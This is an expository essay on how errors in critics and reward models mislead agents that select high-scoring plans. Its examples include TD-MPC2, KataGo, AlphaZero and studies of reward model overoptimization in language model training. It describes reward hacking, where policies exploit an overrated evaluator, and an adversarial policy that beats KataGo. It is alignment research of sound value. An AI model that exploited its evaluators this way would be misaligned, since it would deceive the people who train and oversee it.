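Both sides accept that a critic's errors are dangerous in an agent that compares scores before it acts. They disagree about how likely such an agent is to consider a plan that its critic badly overrates. The likelihood depends on how many plans the agent compares, where they come from and how wrong their scores can be.

### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose an agent scores 100 plans and takes the one with the highest score. The true quality of each plan is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the quality plus an independent error from the same curve, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the best score averages

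√2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the chosen plan's score. The agent picks a plan with a score of 3.5 and gets one worth about 1.8. An agent can fall short in this way just by picking the highest-scoring plan, even if, unlike Turner's grader-optimizers, it doesn't aim at high scores for their own sake.

The agent has still done well, since the average quality of a random plan is 0 and even with perfect scores it would have found a plan with a quality of only 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the best score rises to about 5.4 and the quality of the chosen plan to 2.7, so the plan is better even though the gap between score and quality is wider. Choosing from more plans helps as long as errors are equally large for every plan.

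### Larger errors on unfamiliar plans

Now suppose 1 per cent of the plans are unfamiliar. They are as good as the others on average, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10.

| Plans compared | Quality of the chosen plan if all errors are small | Quality of the chosen plan if 1 per cent are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

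The single unfamiliar plan among 100 has the highest score a little over a third of the time, but among 1,000 plans, one of the ten unfamiliar ones has the highest score 98 per cent of the time. If the error in a plan's score has standard deviation σ, a plan with score S has an expected quality of S/(1 + σ²), so an unfamiliar plan that scores 15 has an expected quality of only about 0.15. An agent that compares 1,000 plans therefore does much worse than one that compares 100.

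If the unfamiliar plans are also worse, with an average quality of −5, the best-scored of 10,000 plans has a quality of about −4.75, and the agent would have done better to pick at random.

An agent that could tell which plans were unfamiliar would avoid this. It would divide their scores by 101 and the other scores by 2, and the plan it chose from 10,000 would again be worth about 2.7. The agent could also leave unfamiliar plans out of the comparison, as the objector in the LessWrong discussion expects capable agents to do.

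### Ten thousand faces

In the objector's face example, sampling from all possible images in proportion to the exponential of the face detector's scores would mostly produce meaningless patterns. But a good generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture, so the five highest-scoring of 10,000 generated pictures should all show faces. The scores determine which of these pictures are selected, but they don't influence which pictures the generator produces.

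The answerer agrees with the prediction and measures the selection in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, so picking one picture from 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and keeping five takes about 11. If it takes n bits to get a misleading picture out of the generator, you can safely use slightly fewer than n. The answerer concedes that n may be so large that this never matters in practice, but points out that one could repeat the selection.

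Suppose the generator produces a misleading picture once in a million draws (about 20 bits). Then 10,000 draws have a 1 per cent chance of containing one, and a million draws have a 63 per cent chance. If designers repeatedly retrained the generator on the winning pictures, they would need much less selection in each round. If each round doubled the odds of a misleading picture, the odds would rise from one in a million to about even in 20 rounds.

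This assumes that the early rounds produce something to reinforce, either a misleading picture or ordinary ones that share some of its features. If they do, the selection changes the generator, so the generator no longer protects the selection. The answerer expects the same result from rewarding the generator directly for high scores. So the objector's five faces are good evidence about an agent that filters proposals from a fixed source, but weak evidence about one whose source keeps learning from the scores.

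### A planner with an inflated critic

TD-MPC2 is an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and it is the kind of agent the model-based argument describes. At every step, its planner samples sequences of H actions, uses a learned model to predict where they lead, and scores each sequence by

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴV(sₕ), with h = H.

The planner concentrates its sampling around the best sequences, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the next state. The last term in each sequence's score is the critic's estimate for the sequence's final state, so that estimate affects every comparison between sequences.

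*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the average return over 100 episodes. The critic's error was 15 per cent when a one-legged robot with 4 controls had to stand, and 231 per cent when a dog with 36 controls had to trot. On two tasks for a humanoid with 61 controls, the errors were 746 and 2,159 per cent. The last figure means the critic's estimate was more than 22 times the true value.

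These errors persisted even though the agent kept acting and learning, which usually corrects an inflated estimate. Lin and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the robot's actions, but the critic learns the value of a second, simpler policy, using targets computed from the actions that policy proposes. The planner seldom chooses those actions, so the robot doesn't collect the data that would show the targets to be wrong.

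They illustrate this with a small world that has two end states, one of which the critic overrates. A planner that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always finds the best route, which earns a reward of 10, so it never visits the overrated state and never corrects its score. If the same planner starts on the right, the uncorrected score leads it to the worse end state. An agent that went wherever its critic's score was highest would have visited the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

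To reduce the mismatch, Lin and colleagues added a term to the simpler policy's loss that keeps the policy close to the actions the planner took. The change took fewer than ten lines of code. Overestimation fell substantially on all four tasks. The average return more than doubled on a set of humanoid movement tasks but rose only slightly across seven other tasks. They noticed that the original agent made exaggerated movements, which they linked to its overestimated values.

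This is good evidence that a planning agent's critic can give badly inflated scores throughout training. The evidence that the inflation made the planner pick bad plans is less direct. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's score doesn't change which plan the planner picks. The fix also altered the simpler policy, which the planner uses along with the critic, so part of the improvement may have come from the change to the policy.

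Planning further ahead reduces a planner's dependence on its critic, but only slowly. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, planning H steps ahead multiplies the effect of the critic's errors by at most γᴴ⁻¹, compared with an agent that takes the highest-scoring action. With a discount of 0.99 and three steps, this factor is 0.98. Suppose the delivery robot's planner correctly predicts no reward on the roof, but the critic scores every state there at 4,000. The planner would have to look about 590 steps past the robot's arrival before the discounted score fell below 10.5.

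### Unusual positions in Go

KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) examines positions that the network misjudges, in which a group of stones forms a ring. In some, the group was already lost. Swapping the colour of a single stone, which completed or broke the ring, could change the network's evaluation dramatically.

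More search doesn't reliably make up for this. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against the updated program when KataGo used 65,536 search steps for each move. Human players find the positions easy to handle.

KataGo met these positions because researchers had trained an opponent to exploit its mistakes. Its own search also looks for positions with high evaluations, but it still beats people in ordinary games. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion makes a similar point about chatbots: many inputs make a chatbot misbehave, but people who aren't trying to break it rarely see the problem, because the chatbot doesn't try to bring those inputs about. KataGo is a stronger example because it does search for high scores. Its search appears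 to stay mostly among positions that the network evaluates accurately, unless an opponent steers the game elsewhere.

A Go program also gets its plans from a network trained on a huge number of games under fixed rules. The answerer's example of Tesla suggests that an agent that invents new technology would have less of this protection.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Like KataGo, it searches a tree of possible moves and uses a network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. One opponent of Turner's thesis that reward is not the optimization target complained that the thesis treats agents like AlphaZero as annoying exceptions, even though we should expect capable agents to plan.

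Turner replied that the thesis holds for AlphaZero too. Reward trained the network that evaluates positions, but that doesn't mean the whole program optimizes reward. It might optimize something that was correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that AlphaZero optimizes reward if most of its power came from searching over the reward itself.

The opponent answered that this does happen with enough search. As the search tree grows, the results of finished games replace the network's estimates, and the network's errors matter less and less. In this view, the network is a cache that saves the search some work. As evidence, the opponent cited Go programs of this type, which give up territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain. Their reward depends on winning, not the margin, and a program that had come to value territory for its own sake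 would keep it.

The claim about unlimited search is sound, but real searches are limited. If a position has 200 legal moves, 65,536 search steps spread evenly would cover only a little more than two moves ahead. Real programs look much further along a few promising lines, but the network helps pick those lines, so its errors also affect which lines the search skips. KataGo's losses show that an error can persist even after a great deal of search.

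AlphaZero relies on its network's score wherever the search stops before the game ends. For a critic's errors, this matters more than whether AlphaZero's target is reward or something else. Go is also a favourable case, because the program has the exact rules and can compute the true result of any finished game. A delivery robot would have to predict the result with a learned model, which may also be wrong about the roof.

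The same opponent argues that Turner's thesis is wrong even when restricted to model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that adapts its behaviour to maximize reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can take the history of its rewards as input. If the reward switches levers often during training, the network learns to change levers after, say, five failures in a row. Its weights stay fixed when it changes levers, so no update causes the change.

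The second agent has learned a procedure for finding reward, even though its training algorithm had no model of the levers. PPO can therefore produce an agent that does more than repeat what worked before. But this example doesn't establish that such agents usually learn to seek reward, and Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent didn't, although it also received its past rewards as input.

### A reward model is not a critic

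In language model training, much of the evidence about selection concerns reward models. Their scores serve as the reward that a critic, if there is one, is trained to predict.

Visiting an overrated state can correct a critic, but when a reward model overrates an unfamiliar response, the language model receives the inflated score as its reward. Writing the response again earns the same score, so an accurate critic learns to predict that score. Only new judgments from people, or from some better source, can correct the reward model's error.

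The ActorCriticBot argument assumes that the agent never reaches the overrated state, so it also doesn't apply in the same way to this kind of training. The reward model scores every response the language model writes, including responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. As the language model changes, its responses can drift away from that data, and training still reinforces whichever ones score well.

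### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences, and then optimized the language model to raise the proxy's score. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

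Their measure of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original language model's. One way to optimize is to draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score, known as best-of-n. By the usual formula, its divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n, with the natural logarithm,

which is about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

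R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of its training data. Both curves rise at first and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain is back to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so in this example best-of-n would hardly ever reach it. Reinforcement learning can move far from the original model without so many responses per prompt, because each update builds on the previous ones.

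At the same divergence from the original model, reinforcement learning had both improved and spoiled the responses less than best-of-n. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimization against the proxy. However, the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward was about the same as for smaller models, and the gold reward peaked at a similar divergence. A penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward.

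This can happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgments, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well too. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, much as the two-weight critic relied on money. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

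### Responses outside the reward model's data

A falling gold reward doesn't by itself show that unfamiliar responses are the problem, because the reward model might be wrong about familiar ones too. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* by separating responses that the reward model's training data supported from those they didn't. They also trained the reward model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in those data. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained even one token with a predicted probability of zero at that point.

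The proxy and the gold model each scored responses from a training run against the original language model's responses to the same prompts. They agreed about which response was better in 75.91 per cent of pairs with supported responses, but in only 58.10 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so the difference in agreement may also reflect other ways in which late responses differ from early ones.

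Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), uses the critic to discourage such responses. The critic's target is

the usual target r + γV(s′) if the data support the token, and Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) otherwise,

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. An unsupported token therefore gets the worst possible value, however highly the reward model would score the finished response. The idea resembles CQL, which lowers a critic's scores for untried actions, but here the changed critic keeps the language model away from the reward model's errors. Scores for supported tokens stay the same once the language model no longer uses unsupported ones.

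In experiments with proxies of three sizes, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than that of any other method tested. With most of the other methods, the gold reward eventually fell, and the number of unsupported tokens in their responses rose sharply when it did. These included methods that combined four reward models, which could all overrate the same unfamiliar response. BSPO also kept the gold reward from falling at divergences from the original language model where a KL penalty no longer did, which suggests that this divergence is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

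These results give the clearest support here for the view that errors outside the evaluator's training data affect what a policy learns. But the errors were in a reward model, and the language model kept producing outputs that the reward model scored wrongly. The results don't imply that a critic's score for an unvisited state would have a similar effect. Dai and colleagues also point out that people's judgments are less consistent than a gold model's, and that their method assumes the reward model has learned people's preferences well.

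### How much selection the data can support

The worked example with 100 plans turns out to be a fair model of this kind of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The agent chooses among them using M comparisons between pairs. They prove that a policy with divergence K can improve on the average response by at most

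σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part that involves K comes from an upper bound on the gain, K/t + tσ²/2, which holds for every positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the best of 100 responses with perfect scores, K is about 3.6 and the bound is 2.69 standard deviations. The actual average gain is 2.51, so best-of-n gets close to the bound.

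The part that involves M means that more selection eventually stops helping unless there are more comparisons to guide it. Extra data helps only a little. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should increase K in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model, and the smallest proxy had 0.6 billion. For each amount of data, the peak was the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root is hard to confirm for this proxy.

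In the theory's best case, an ideal proxy gives the average score to any response that appears in no comparison, so extra selection can stop helping but can't make the result worse. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues found require a proxy that gives some responses higher scores than its data justify. Aouad and colleagues selected from fixed pools of responses and trained no language model on the scores, so their results apply better to the filter in the objector's face example than to a generator that keeps learning.

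### Training without a critic

According to *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), most recent methods for training language models avoid using a critic because one as large as the language model takes a lot of computation to train and is often inaccurate. A long chain of reasoning may receive a single reward at the end, which gives the critic little to learn from.

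The best-known alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, set the two advantages side by side, for tasks with a single reward G at the end and no discount:

PPO: A = G − V(s), and GRPO: A = (G − group average)/(group standard deviation).

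Suppose a language model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. No network estimates the value of an unfinished response, so this method has no equivalent of the roof's 4,000.

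Errors in the reward itself remain. If the reward comes from a reward model, GRPO reinforces whatever that model scores too highly. On mathematical problems, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model, and a response that the checker wrongly accepts gets the full reward.

Even with a critic, PPO in this form is less vulnerable to the critic's errors than the robot was. The critic's estimate enters the advantage only as a baseline, so its errors make learning noisier without favouring any particular token. Such errors can still harm the actor. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to a trained critic's output, performance fell steadily as the noise increased and finally collapsed.

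To tell whether a critic is worth using, they calculate

EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G),

the share of the variation in returns that the critic explains. If the share is negative, the group average is the better baseline. Their method, EVPO, checks this for every batch and switches between the two.

The better fixed method depended on the task. On competition mathematics, GRPO solved 37.9 per cent of the problems and PPO solved 37.3 per cent. PPO's critic helped a great deal on three tasks that require a series of actions. In one of these, crossing a frozen lake in a grid world, PPO succeeded in 61.1 per cent of attempts and GRPO in 23.4 per cent. EVPO beat both methods on all four tasks.

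Liu and colleagues reintroduce critics with less computation by using two small ones to guide a much larger language model. Both critics start from the same pretrained network, and when they trained on the same data they gave nearly identical scores, so averaging the scores helped little. Training each critic on different responses to the same prompts made their estimates differ and improved the language model's results. With this and some related changes, test performance was more than 6 per cent higher than with ordinary PPO for a language model with 4 billion parameters, and about 3 per cent higher for models with 8 and 14 billion.
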